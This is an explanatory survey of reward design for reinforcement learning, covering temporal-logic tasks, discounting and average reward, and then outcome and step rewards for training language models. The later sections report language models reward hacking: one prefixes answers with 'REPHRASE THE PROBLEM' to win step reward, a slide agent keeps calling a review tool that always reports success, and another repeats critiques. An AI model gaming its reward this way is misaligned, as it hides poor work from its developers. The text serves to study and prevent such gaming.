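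Their method changes the scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues in two ways. First, the reward for a success starts small and grows with the number of successes so far in the run, up to a limit, so a few easy successes on the way to a trap earn little reward. The discount after a success is 1 minus its reward. Second, the method updates the table for every automaton state after each step, using hypothetical experiences like those in earlier sections.

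The two older schemes learned more slowly than the full method in all three test environments. On a frozen lake of 64 cells, they had barely begun to converge after 1.2 million steps, while the full method found the best policy after about 150,000. In a larger office environment with icy patches, the reachability reward needed the most steps of all the methods.

Most of the gain on the frozen lake came from the extra updates on hypothetical experiences. Shao and Kwiatkowska also tested these updates without the growing reward, leaving the reward scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues unchanged. This version also converged after about 150,000 steps, at least eight times as fast as the same scheme without the extra updates. The extra updates make each step take more computing. In the office environment, six million steps took 236 seconds with both changes and 171 seconds with the growing reward alone.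 But the version with both changes found the best policy after 27.5 seconds, while the version with only the growing reward took 96.8 seconds.

The frozen lake results are slow compared with the 0.94 and 2.08 seconds (roughly 180,000 and 390,000 steps) on frozenLarge in the 2020 search. The tasks may differ, but some of the gap is probably due to tuning.

Shao and Kwiatkowska also varied the settings of their method in one small environment. The method did not reach the best policy with a maximum reward of 0.5 per success, which means a heavy discount, or with γ = 0.9. Lowering the maximum reward from 0.1 to 0.01, or raising γ from 0.99 to 0.995, did no harm. In that environment, at least, a designer who was unsure could choose discount factors closer to 1 with little loss.

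None of these comparisons involves neural networks, and the PPO experiments in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* do not compare reward schemes. It is still unclear whether the biased discount keeps its advantage in larger environments.

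## Average reward per step

The schemes for endless tasks described so far stop the run at random or discount later rewards, and both approaches need a parameter close to 1. Scoring a policy by its average reward per step needs no such parameter. If a run brings the rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the score is the expected value of

(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N) / N

as N grows without limit. Early and late rewards count equally, and no finite beginning affects the result. A route with twenty successes and then a trap averages exactly 0, whereas the reachability reward gives it 0.18 at ζ = 0.99.

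Average reward also suits agents that cannot be reset. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, mention monitoring and industrial process control, where the agent learns during a single uninterrupted run. They argue that discounting suits these tasks poorly because learning becomes slow and unstable as γ approaches 1.

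### Averaging the successes

Giving a reward of +1 per success and taking the average is still not faithful, because in the earlier patrol example the risky route averages 0.9 and the safe one only 0.5.

A designer could try to correct this with a reward machine, an automaton that outputs a reward at every step and whose state stores part of the history. For example, the machine could output 1 at every step that is a success or immediately follows one. Both patrol loops would then give a reward of 1 at every step, so the risky route would average 0.9 and the safe route 1, which is the right order. But if the safe loop succeeded only at every third step, it would average 2/3 and rank below the risky route again.

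In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Alur, Bansal and colleagues prove that more memory does not solve the problem if the machine reads only the labels. For the task "infinitely often", every such machine ranks the routes wrongly in some environment. The proof constructs a safe loop whose successes are so rare that a faster loop has a higher average reward, even though the agent reaches it with a probability below 1.

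The designer can also keep the random jumps to a target state and give a reward of 1 at every step after the jump. The average reward then equals the probability of reaching the target, but the designer again has to choose ζ without knowing the threshold.

### Why no discounted scheme fits every environment

Alur and colleagues also prove a stronger result about discounting, which holds even for the simple task of reaching a goal. Suppose an agent can take a direct path, which reaches the goal in one step with probability 0.9 and otherwise ends in a trap. Or it can spend one step entering a waiting room, where a door to the goal opens with probability q at each step. Waiting succeeds with probability 1. If the only reward is a 1 for reaching the goal, waiting has the higher discounted return only when

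γ > 1 / (1 + q/9)

This threshold is about 0.9989 for q = 0.01 and 0.99999 for q = 0.0001. It is always below 1, but it exceeds any γ chosen in advance if the door opens rarely enough.

The theorem covers every reward scheme, including those whose rewards depend on the whole history. If the door never opens and the direct path always works, a faithful scheme must give the direct path a higher return by some margin. Because of discounting, rewards after a certain step add almost nothing to the return. If the door is instead certain to open eventually, but almost never before that step, and the direct path fails very rarely, both returns barely change. The direct path still has the higher return, although waiting is now certain to succeed and the direct path is not.

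This does not contradict the proofs for the reachability reward or the biased discount. Those proofs start from a given environment and show that a suitable parameter exists for it, such as a γ that is high enough for a particular door. In the theorem, the designer fixes the rewards and γ first, and the transition probabilities can then take any values, so no single γ is high enough for every door.

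With discounting, a nearly maximal return also doesn't always mean a nearly maximal probability of success. Suppose a robot must never enter a danger zone and can stay where it is. If staying is perfectly safe, it succeeds with probability 1. But if each step carries a one-in-a-million risk of sliding into the zone, it eventually fails with probability 1, yet its discounted return barely changes. Alur and colleagues use this kind of jump in the probability of success to show that no discounted scheme can guarantee this link in general, even if it modifies the environment, as long as each modified step uses at most one real step.

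### A reward machine that draws a map

Alur and colleagues left open whether a reward machine that reads the environment's states and actions as well as its labels could make average reward faithful for every task. Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) prove in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* that it can, using a machine that needs no parameter and no transition probabilities.

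If the designer knows which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are, a program can find regions of the product of environment and automaton where the agent can keep succeeding forever. For each region, the program fixes one action per state that keeps the agent in the region and lets it succeed repeatedly. The machine gives a reward of 1 for every step in such a region, whether or not the step is a success, and permanently stops giving rewards if the agent deviates from the fixed actions. A slow loop therefore gets the same average reward as a fast one, and the patrol routes average 0.9 and 1 per step.

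The fixed actions are necessary. If the machine rewarded the charger robot merely for being in such a region, and the robot could also wait in the hall, it would collect a reward of 1 per step by waiting there forever.

When the possible transitions are unknown, the machine builds a map of them and calculates the regions from it. Its memory contains the automaton's state, the set of all transitions seen so far, and a flag that shows whether the agent has deviated. When the machine discovers a new transition, it sets the flag again, because the old regions may have been wrong.

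For example, suppose a charger robot has taken the short cut and returned to the hall. This looks like a safe loop, so the automaton starts to give a reward of 1 per step. If the robot keeps taking the short cut, it eventually slides into the danger zone. The automaton then moves to "broken" and the rewards stop, so the run averages 0. A robot that always takes the road receives 1 at every step once the map contains its loop, so it averages 1.

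The same argument works in general. An agent that stays in an apparent region forever will, with probability 1, eventually see every transition that its actions there can cause. If the map still shows a safe loop after that, the loop is safe. A policy's average reward can therefore never exceed its probability of doing the task. Le and colleagues also show that for any policy there is one whose average reward is at least the first policy's success probability. Together, these facts make the scheme faithful. They also guarantee that a policy whose average reward is within 0.01 of the maximum has a success probability within 0.01 of the best, which discounting cannot guarantee.

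The drawback is the size of the memory. The product for the charger robot has ten possible transitions, so there are up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 maps, and with 100 possible transitions there would be up to about 10³⁰. Le and colleagues acknowledge that the general construction is exponentially large. If the designer knows the possible transitions, the machine needs only about as many states as the automaton.

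Learning from these rewards requires an algorithm for average reward, and the standard convergence proofs assume that the agent can always correct its mistakes. Le and colleagues therefore solve a series of discounted problems. In stage k, they run a standard algorithm with γ = 1 − 1/k until its error is at most 1/k with probability at least 1 − 1/k². The failure probabilities sum to about 1.64, so the expected number of failed stages is finite. With probability 1, all policies from some stage onwards are optimal.

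Like the method of Palasamudram and colleagues, the algorithm cannot detect when it has reached that stage. No algorithm can give a general guarantee after a finite time, because very rare transitions that it has not yet seen can change which policy is best. The algorithm also reintroduces a discount factor, but raises it automatically, to γ = 0.99 at stage 100 and 0.9999 at stage 10,000.

### Q-learning without a discount

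Wan, Naik and Sutton (2020), in *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, describe an algorithm that maximises the average directly. Differential Q-learning keeps a table of entries and a single estimate r̄ of the best possible average reward. After each step, it calculates the error

δ = r − r̄ + best Q in s′ − Q(s, a)

and makes two updates:

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α · δ

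new r̄ = old r̄ + η · α · δ

The constant η (eta) sets how fast the estimate of the average reward, r̄, changes relative to the table. Suppose an entry is 2, the step gives a reward of 1, the best next entry is 2.3 and r̄ is 0.4. The error is 1 − 0.4 + 2.3 − 2 = 0.9. With α = η = 0.1, the entry rises to 2.09 and r̄ to 0.409.

An entry now measures how good an action is compared with the others, instead of estimating the sum of all future rewards. In the safe patrol loop, where r̄ should be 0.5, the entry just before a success is 0.5 higher than the entry just after it.

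The algorithm converges with probability 1 if the environment is communicating, meaning that some policy can reach any state from any other. The proof also requires that the differences between the correct entries are unique, that the learning rates shrink suitably, and that the agent keeps updating every entry without updating some less and less often.

The patrol task is not communicating, and no single r̄ fits it. In the trap, every step gives a reward of 0 and returns to the same state, so δ equals −r̄ and the estimate falls towards 0. In the risky loop, the estimate rises towards 1.

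### Tasks that no beginning can spoil

Kazemi and colleagues use differential Q-learning for temporal logic tasks, but restrict both the tasks and the environments. They first presented the method in 2022, in *Translating Omega-Regular Specifications to Average Objectives for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*.

The tasks must be absolute liveness properties, meaning that adding any finite beginning to a run that satisfies the task gives a run that still satisfies it. "Reach the charger infinitely often" and "stay in room a for good from some moment on" both qualify. "Never enter the danger zone" does not, because the added beginning could enter the zone.

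The environment must be communicating, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other. The best success probability for an absolute liveness task is then either 0 or 1, because an agent that can reach a good loop can keep trying until it does. The agent therefore never has to choose between a fast loop that might fail and a slow one that is certain to succeed, which is where the simple reward goes wrong. It may still prefer the faster of two good loops, but this is harmless because both satisfy the task.

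However, the automaton can contain traps even when the environment has none. The automaton for the task "stay in room a for good, or stay out of it for good" requires a guess, as in the earlier two-room example, and a wrong guess is permanent without a reset. Kazemi and colleagues add an action that returns the automaton to its initial state and leaves the robot where it is. Each use incurs a penalty, and every accepting transition still gives a reward of +1.

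Letting the agent reset the automaton makes the product communicating, because the agent can get from any product state to any other by travelling to the environment's starting state, resetting the automaton, and following a path from there to the destination. A reset erases the automaton's record of the past, but this is harmless for an absolute liveness task as long as the agent resets only finitely often.

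The penalty for resetting must be large enough to prevent endless resets. Suppose the charger robot's task is weakened to "from some moment on, never enter danger and keep reaching the charger", and the robot can reset the automaton from "broken" to "safe" in one step. This slightly simplifies the full construction. The robot averages a reward of 1/3 per step on the road. On the short cut, with a reset after every slide, it averages 0.45 minus 0.05 times the penalty. With a penalty of 1, the short cut gives a higher average, 0.40, although the robot keeps entering danger. The road gives a higher average only if the penalty is above about 2.3.

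Kazemi and colleagues prove that a penalty is large enough if it exceeds 1/p, where p is the lowest long-run frequency of resets among fixed policies that never stop resetting. Le and colleagues point out that calculating p requires knowledge of the environment. The penalty is thus another parameter with an unknown threshold, like ζ.

The extended paper also allows weakly communicating environments, which may contain extra states that the agent eventually leaves permanently, whatever it does. For these environments, the task must also meet another condition: removing any finite beginning from a run must not change whether the run satisfies the task. "Reach the charger infinitely often" still qualifies, but "reach the charger once" does not, because the removed part may contain the only visit. The patrol task remains excluded because its loops and its trap are separate regions that the robot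 can never leave.

### Experiments with and without resets

Kazemi and colleagues compared their scheme with the reachability reward and with Bozkurt and colleagues' scheme, which uses two discount factors. Both of these baselines used ordinary Q-learning. All the test environments were communicating, and the tasks were all absolute liveness properties.

In the first experiment, no method could reset the environment. Each method was trained on each task with 200 random combinations of settings, for 10 million steps per combination. On many tasks, no combination for the older schemes produced a policy with any chance of success. The average-reward scheme had at least one combination for every task that produced a policy with a success probability of 1. Some combinations failed under this scheme too, so it still needs tuning.

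This comparison favours the new scheme, since the older ones were designed for training with resets. In the second experiment, only the older schemes could use resets. Kazemi and colleagues tuned every method by hand for speed and checked that the learned policies were optimal. The table shows the learning times in seconds, averaged over five runs.

| Task | Product states | Average reward, no resets | Reachability reward, resets | Two discount factors, resets |
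|---|---|---|---|---|
| adverse | 507 | 8.51 | 7.09 | 12.56 |
| frozenSmall | 64 | 0.99 | 20.23 | 9.88 |
| frozenLarge | 256 | 4.07 | 3.88 | 8.79 |
| windy | 366 | 1.40 | 1.81 | 2.61 |
| windyStoch | 390 | 2.97 | 3.91 | 2.53 |
| grid5x5 | 100 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 1.02 |
| ishift | 29 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| doublegrid | 5,183 | 16.43 | 3.45 | 3.09 |
| busyRingMC2 | 288 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| busyRingMC4 | 15,426 | 6.08 | 3.94 | 2.33 |

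Each of the three methods was the fastest on three tasks, and all three tied on busyRingMC2. This is a good result for average reward, whose agent has to recover from its own mistakes. But average reward was the slowest on the two largest products, and on doublegrid it took about five times as long as the two discount factors.

A reset penalty of 1 was enough on eight of the ten tasks, but doublegrid used 2 and adverse used 150, so a designer cannot rely on the default. Some of the task names also appear in the 2020 search, but the times are not comparable because the products have different sizes.

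### Density, variance and software

Kazemi and colleagues' scheme is as dense as the simple reward, because it rewards every success. The map-drawing machine gives a reward at every step once the agent follows a known good loop, but gives none until the agent has completed one. In a large environment, the agent could wait a long time for its first reward.

Neither scheme adds random stops. In the patrol task, the map-drawing machine gives the risky route a standard deviation of 0.3 and the safe route a standard deviation of 0, as the biased discount does on the same scale. In a communicating environment, every run of an optimal policy has the same long-run average reward, so luck affects only estimates from finite runs. However, differential Q-learning uses its estimate of the average reward, r̄, in every update, so an error in r̄ affects the whole table.

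Average reward does worst on compatibility with off-the-shelf algorithms. The 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists PPO, SAC, TD3, DQN and A2C as the standard algorithms in Stable-Baselines3, a widely used library. All five normally use a discount, unlike the differential Q-learning in Mungojerrie. Researchers have published average-reward versions of popular neural-network algorithms, but a designer who wants one will usually have to add it to the library. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) describes one such version, of SAC, by Hisaki and Ono. Kazemi and colleagues tested only tabular learning and left neural networks to future work.

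Training without resets is also difficult in itself. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) trained four discounted algorithms on five simulated robots without resets. Adding random resets, at most one per hundred steps on average, made the final policies significantly better overall. Without resets, a humanoid robot learning to stand up stayed stuck in a small range of poor positions. A swimming robot's joint angle drifted to values the agent had never seen, although they described the same physical positions as smaller angles.

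The same study supports a compromise called reward centering, which keeps the discount but subtracts an estimate of the average reward from every reward. With an average reward of 0.5 and γ = 0.9999, every state's value includes the same 5,000, and a neural network has to learn much smaller differences between states on top of it. Subtracting the average removes this shared amount. Centering improved all the tested algorithms. Their final performance still declined as γ approached 1, but much less sharply than without centering.

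## Outcome rewards and step rewards for language models

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is the policy, the question and the text so far are the state, and the next token is the action. The episode ends when the answer is complete. If a program can check the result, as in mathematics or coding, designers usually give a reward of 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for any other, which is called an outcome reward.

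Without discounting, the outcome reward is faithful only to the task of satisfying the checker, so it doesn't ensure sound reasoning. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) points out that an answer with errors along the way still earns the reward if it reaches the right result. The reward is also very sparse, because a response that may be thousands of tokens long gets only one number.

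### Comparing answers to the same question

When designers train a language model with PPO, the critic is typically another model of similar size. It takes a lot of memory, and it is hard to train when only the last token brings a reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which needs no critic. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the checker scores them. The advantage of answer i, which has reward rᵢ, is

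Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Every token in the answer gets this same advantage. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative one less probable.

If two of eight answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. A useful step in a wrong answer becomes less probable along with the mistake that followed it. Over many groups, these errors average out because useful steps appear more often in correct answers.

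Dividing by the standard deviation changes the objective slightly by giving extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never solves. With large groups, the average update increases the sum of arcsin √p over all questions instead of the average of p, where p is the model's success rate on a question. A model that solves one question every time and another 38% of the time scores higher on this measure than a model that solves both 70% of the time, although its average success rate is lower. The difference matters only if getting better at one question makes the model worse at another.

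*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO saves the memory a critic would use but often needs far more answers per question than PPO. With a library that includes GRPO, the designer only has to supply the questions and the checker.

### Groups without a signal

If all answers in a group get the same score, every advantage is 0 and the rewards have no effect on the update. The table shows how often this happens.

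| Success rate on the question | 8 answers | 16 answers | 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 10% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% | almost never |

The figures for 99% and 90% are the same as for 1% and 10%, because a group of all correct answers has no differences in reward either. Larger groups produce a signal more often but require more compute. At a success rate of 1%, the model writes an average of 100 answers for each correct one, whatever the group size.

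Success rates are often low on long tasks. If a task has 20 stages and the model gets each one right with probability 0.95, it completes the task 36% of the time. At 0.8 per stage, this falls to 1.2%, and at 0.5 it falls to one in a million, as in the 20-choice task.

The scheme can work very well when the model starts with some ability. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek-AI trained a large model with GRPO, using 16 answers per question. It used fixed rules to reward correct results and the required format. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 updates with 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers in all.

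DeepSeek-AI had earlier tried the method on two smaller models, but they consistently failed to improve on AIME and tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Size was probably not the only reason, because in a later experiment a small model already specialised in mathematics reached 22.3% after about 10,000 updates, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version.

### Useful and harmful variance

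In the patrol task, the robot can take the same route twice and get different returns because the environment is random. A rule-based checker always gives the same answer the same score, so the outcome reward varies only because the model writes different answers. GRPO learns from this variation. If the model solves a question with probability p, the variance of the reward is p · (1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and only about 0.01 at p = 0.01.

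*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this variance between answers from noise in the estimated updates, which is what "variance" more commonly means. Noise slows learning, but the paper proves that too little variance between answers also slows it. If v is the average variance between answers at the start of training, the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to v^(−1/3), so a variance a thousand times smaller makes this minimum time ten times as long. The proof assumes exact updates, without noise.

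One experiment compared reward models, which are trained to score whole answers as people would. One reward model ranked every pair of answers correctly but gave them similar scores, with a variance of 0.111. Another ranked only 66% of pairs correctly, but its scores had a variance of 0.630. A language model with 2.8 billion parameters improved much more slowly when trained on the perfectly accurate scores than on less accurate scores that separated the answers better. The experiment also used a reward model as the true measure of quality.

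Across the six reward models compared, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the improvement in true quality after one pass through the data, while accuracy on the language model's own answers had a correlation of −0.28. The exact figures mean little because there were so few reward models, and one was built to have low variance. Accuracy also matters more in longer training, where true quality can fall as the language model exploits errors in the scores.

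GRPO compensates for small differences between scores by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so scores of 0.500 and 0.501 become −1 and +1. This also magnifies any random error in the scores, and it doesn't help when all the scores are equal.

When an outcome reward is used to judge a single step in an answer, much of its variance is noise. Suppose the first step is good half the time, and the model solves the question with probability 0.6 after a good first step and 0.4 after a bad one. The variance of the outcome reward is 0.25, but the first step accounts for only 0.01 of it, and later steps account for the rest. It takes about 48 answers with each kind of first step for the difference of 0.2 to reach twice its standard error. An exact score for the first step would show the difference with one answer of each kind.

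### A model that scores each step

Designers have several ways to get such scores. The table compares them with the outcome reward.

| Scheme | What it scores | Main cost | Code needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| outcome reward | the finished answer | several answers per question | standard GRPO and a checker |
| step-scoring model | each reasoning step | step labels and a second model | dividing answers into steps, and an advantage for each step |
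| progress reward | the change in the chance of success at each step | many completions of partial answers, and a second model | the same, combined with the outcome reward |
| on-policy distillation | each token | a teacher model that reads every answer | comparing two sets of token probabilities |
| self-distillation | each token | a second reading by the same model, and extra information such as a solution | the same, with the extra information hidden from the student |

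Step-scoring models, or process reward models, originally learned from human judgements. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long tasks, describes a 2023 comparison by Lightman and colleagues in which models trained on step labels clearly beat models trained on final answers. The comparison, which required 800,000 human labels, measured how well the models selected correct solutions and did not use their scores as training rewards.

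Later methods generate the labels automatically. A language model completes a partial answer many times, and the share of completions that reach the correct result becomes the score for the last step of the partial answer. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) reports that automated step scores had until then improved reinforcement learning by only 1–2% over outcome scores.

DeepSeekMath adapts GRPO to step scores by subtracting the mean of all step scores in the group and dividing by their standard deviation. A token's advantage is the sum of these adjusted scores for its own step and all later ones, so it depends on the number of steps. If every step has an adjusted score of 0.5, the first token's advantage is 5 in a ten-step answer and 2 in a four-step one. A model could therefore get larger advantages by splitting good reasoning into more steps.

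DeepSeek-AI gives three reasons for not using step-scoring models in its 2025 work:

- General reasoning has no clear division into steps.
- It is hard to judge whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labels are too expensive at scale.
- A learned scoring model inevitably leads to reward hacking, in which the trained model finds ways to raise its score without doing the task better. Retraining the scoring model takes more computing and complicates the process.

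DeepSeek-AI found step-scoring models useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale training. It bases this on experience, reports no measurements, and adds that its failed attempts do not prove the approach unworkable. Its concern about reward hacking also applies to learned scores for whole answers. In a later training stage, it used rewards from preference models only in the last 400 of 1,700 updates because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

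### Rewards for progress

Setlur and colleagues argue that a step reward should measure progress, meaning the change in the probability of reaching the right answer. A step that raises this probability from 0.3 to 0.5 earns 0.2, and one that lowers it from 0.3 to 0.1 earns −0.2. A useful step can therefore earn a positive reward even if the final answer is wrong.

They measure how likely a separate policy, the prover, is to succeed when it completes the answer from each point. If the prover were the model itself, the exact rewards would add no information, because a policy-gradient update already compares each step with the average. A prover that is too weak fails after every step, and one that is too strong succeeds after every step, so in both cases the rewards don't distinguish good steps from bad ones.

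One way to build a prover is to let the model try K times and keep a correct answer if there is one. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᴷ. Suppose q is 0.2 after a good step and 0.1 after a bad one, a difference of 0.1. With four attempts, the prover's probabilities are 0.59 and 0.34, a difference of 0.25. With 32 attempts, they are 0.999 and 0.966, a difference of only 0.03. When Setlur and colleagues used such provers to guide a search for answers, four attempts worked better than two or 32.

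In one of their tests, a model had to produce a hidden sequence of tokens and, as in the 20-choice task, earned an outcome reward only for the complete sequence. Adding exact progress rewards made learning about ten times as efficient. They then trained language models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using progress rewards predicted by a learned model. This took one-fifth to one-sixth as many samples as outcome rewards alone and raised test accuracy by more than 6%. The smaller model was the best prover for both, so a weak prover can help a stronger model.

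Training the scoring model takes a lot of computation. Estimating a success probability of about 0.5 with a standard error of 0.1 takes 25 completions, so a ten-step answer needs 250. The method also requires restarting from any partial answer. This is easy with text, but *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) points out that a robot in the real world cannot return to an earlier state at will.

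Exact progress rewards are a form of potential-based shaping, with the prover's success probability as the potential. Over a complete answer, they add up to the outcome minus the prover's initial chance of answering correctly. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that any policy maximising the sum of these rewards also maximises the true reward, whichever prover supplies them. If the rewards are estimates, the possible loss in true reward grows with their error and the number of steps.

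The update that Setlur and colleagues use has no such guarantee, because it credits a step with the expected outcome plus that step's progress, but leaves out later progress. Suppose the trained model succeeds with probability 1 after step a and 0.9 after step b, but the prover succeeds with probability 0.2 after a and 0.6 after b. If the outcome and progress terms have equal weight, b gets 0.3 more credit than a, although a is better. Setlur and colleagues therefore want a prover that distinguishes the model's steps well without disagreeing too much with the model about which steps are good.

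### A reward for rephrasing the problem

Setlur and colleagues also tried using the prover's probability of success as the step reward, instead of the change in that probability. The model learned to begin its answers with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". In one example, it restates the question, writes that it will plug in the values, and gives a result without any working.

Restating a problem makes no progress toward a solution, but a capable prover can still solve the problem afterwards. If it does so 80% of the time, the restatement earns 0.8 under the faulty reward. Its progress reward would be 0, because the prover's chance of success was already 0.8 before the restatement. Correct answers would have earned the model even more, but it never reached them. Setlur and colleagues saw similar results in several training runs.

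The fault would disappear if the algorithm could compare every possible step at every point. The prover's probability of success before the step is the same for all of them, so subtracting it would not change their order. A real algorithm tries only a few steps, so the model can learn to repeat an easy step with a reliable reward before it finds a better one.

Jia and colleagues show that adding up success probabilities can favour the wrong policy even without sampling errors. Suppose an agent can choose between two four-step plans. The first succeeds with probability 0.6, whatever the agent does. The second always succeeds if the agent makes the right last choice, but the prover makes that choice only 20% of the time. The total is 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 for the first plan and 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 1 = 1.6 for the second if the agent chooses correctly, so the agent prefers the first plan even though it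 fails 40% of the time. In Jia and colleagues' own example, the resulting policy falls short of the best one by at least a third of the maximum reward.

*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the general condition for avoiding this. Every action with the highest expected total of step rewards must also have the highest expected outcome. The condition fails even if a worse action only ties with a good one for the highest total. Step scores that look reasonable individually can still violate it.

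### How much more data outcome rewards need

In their main theorem, Jia and colleagues compare two learners that use a fixed collection of recorded runs. One knows the reward for every step, and the other knows only each run's total. The second learner can estimate the step rewards by finding values whose sums match the totals as closely as possible. They prove that it then needs more data than the first, but only by a factor at most polynomial in the number of steps. In their bound, doubling the number of steps requires at most eight times as much data for the same accuracy, other things being equal.

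For example, suppose a run consists of 20 left-or-right choices, and its total reward is the number of correct ones. If the choices are made at random, runs with the right first choice score 1 point higher on average than runs with the wrong one. The other 19 choices add random variation with a standard deviation of about 2.2. About 76 runs are enough for the 1-point difference to be twice its standard error, and the same runs can be used to judge all 20 choices.

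The bound also depends on how well the data cover good behaviour. It includes the largest ratio, over all states and actions, between how often the policy in question reaches a state and takes an action there and how often the recorded runs did. If only one sequence of 20 two-way choices wins, a perfect policy makes the right last choice after 19 correct ones in every run, but random runs do so about once in a million. The ratio is then about a million, so the theorem gives only a weak guarantee.

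Language models are closer to this second case. Their state contains all the text so far, so the last state identifies almost the whole answer. In discussing a related training method, Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio for single actions in this case essentially becomes the ratio for complete runs, which can grow exponentially with length. They also leave learning from newly generated answers, as in GRPO, to future work. Their result is good evidence that hiding the step rewards need not be a serious obstacle when the data already contain good behaviour, but it does not make the first correct answer easier to find.

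### A score for every token

A stronger model can provide a denser signal than a checker. In ordinary distillation, a smaller student model learns to copy a teacher's answers. DeepSeek-AI trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 800,000 samples generated with its large model, and it reached 72.6% accuracy on AIME 2024. A model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 updates reached 47.0%.

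On-policy distillation lets the student write its own answers and uses the teacher only to score them. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) cites a post on the method by Kevin Lu and Thinking Machines Lab from October 2025. A common score for a token is

log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the score is 1.1. If the teacher gives it 0.02, the score is −2.3. The student gets feedback on every token, even if all its answers are wrong, and the method doesn't need a checker.

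However, the expected total score is highest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, so the scheme rewards imitation rather than success at the task. A student that solved 90% of the questions would have a lower expected score than an exact copy of a teacher that solves 70%.

A teacher's scores can also be misleading. In one experiment in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the teacher gave high scores to rare faulty answers, and training made such answers more common until performance collapsed. Repetition may explain the high scores, because each repeated token is easy to predict. Excluding the faulty answers from training let the model recover.

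Self-distillation does not need a larger teacher. As *VASPO* (2026) describes it, the same model reads the student's answer a second time with extra information, such as a reference solution. The training loss is the average difference between the two sets of token probabilities:

loss = average over all tokens of D(q, p)

Here p contains the student's probabilities for the next token, q contains those of the model with the extra information, and D measures how far apart they are. The update changes only the student and treats q as fixed. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) also caps each possible token's contribution to D at 0.05, which prevents a few tokens from dominating the update.

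*Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value* (2026), from Salesforce AI Research, points out that these scores measure how extra information changes the model's predictions, while a step reward should measure how a token changes the chance of success. For example, a model that can see the solution may assign a low probability to a checking step that the student needs. In the paper's tests, the 10% of tokens where the model was most uncertain received 57–71% of the total signal, although the scores were least informative about reasoning quality there. The paper concludes that the method can work if researchers first verify that the scores track success.

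### Long agent tasks

Step rewards are most attractive for agents that use tools over many turns, which may almost never complete a task by chance. In a simulated long task in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026), a single success took more than 12 million attempts, and methods that used only the outcome reward learned nothing. The paper's method rewards the model for reaching intermediate results that a language model extracts from a known solution. It can still converge to the best policy under the outcome reward, but someone has to supply the solution.

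*RSPO* (2026) lists several other ways to construct step rewards for agents and warns that they can conflict with the outcome reward. This happened in *Learning to Present* (2026), where an agent that made slides earned an extra 0.01 for each step that reported success. The tool for reviewing slides always reported success, and the agent came to use almost nothing else. The average reward per step rose from about −0.9 early in training to about −0.1, so the reward curve looked like steady improvement. The paper also attributes this behavior to the lack of a penalty for moving away from the original model.

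Two other papers report similar problems. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model that wrote critiques learned to repeat the same ones, which raised its step reward while its outcome reward fell. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a reward for the model's behaviour stood at about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. These cases show why designers should track the outcome separately, even when they train on a denser reward.

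The best reward scheme may also depend on the model's size. *The Horizon Gap* describes a study of tool-using agents in which smaller models benefited from rewards that changed in stages, while larger ones learned faster with simpler dense rewards.

Step rewards may be most useful early in training. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a video-editing agent trained with GRPO on a weighted sum of outcome and step rewards. With a fixed weight, the step reward kept rising after update 30, but the outcome reward fell. The agent kept gathering evidence with its tools and often stopped before producing a final result. Reducing the step reward's weight to zero between updates 20 and 30, then training on the outcome reward alone, lessened the problem.
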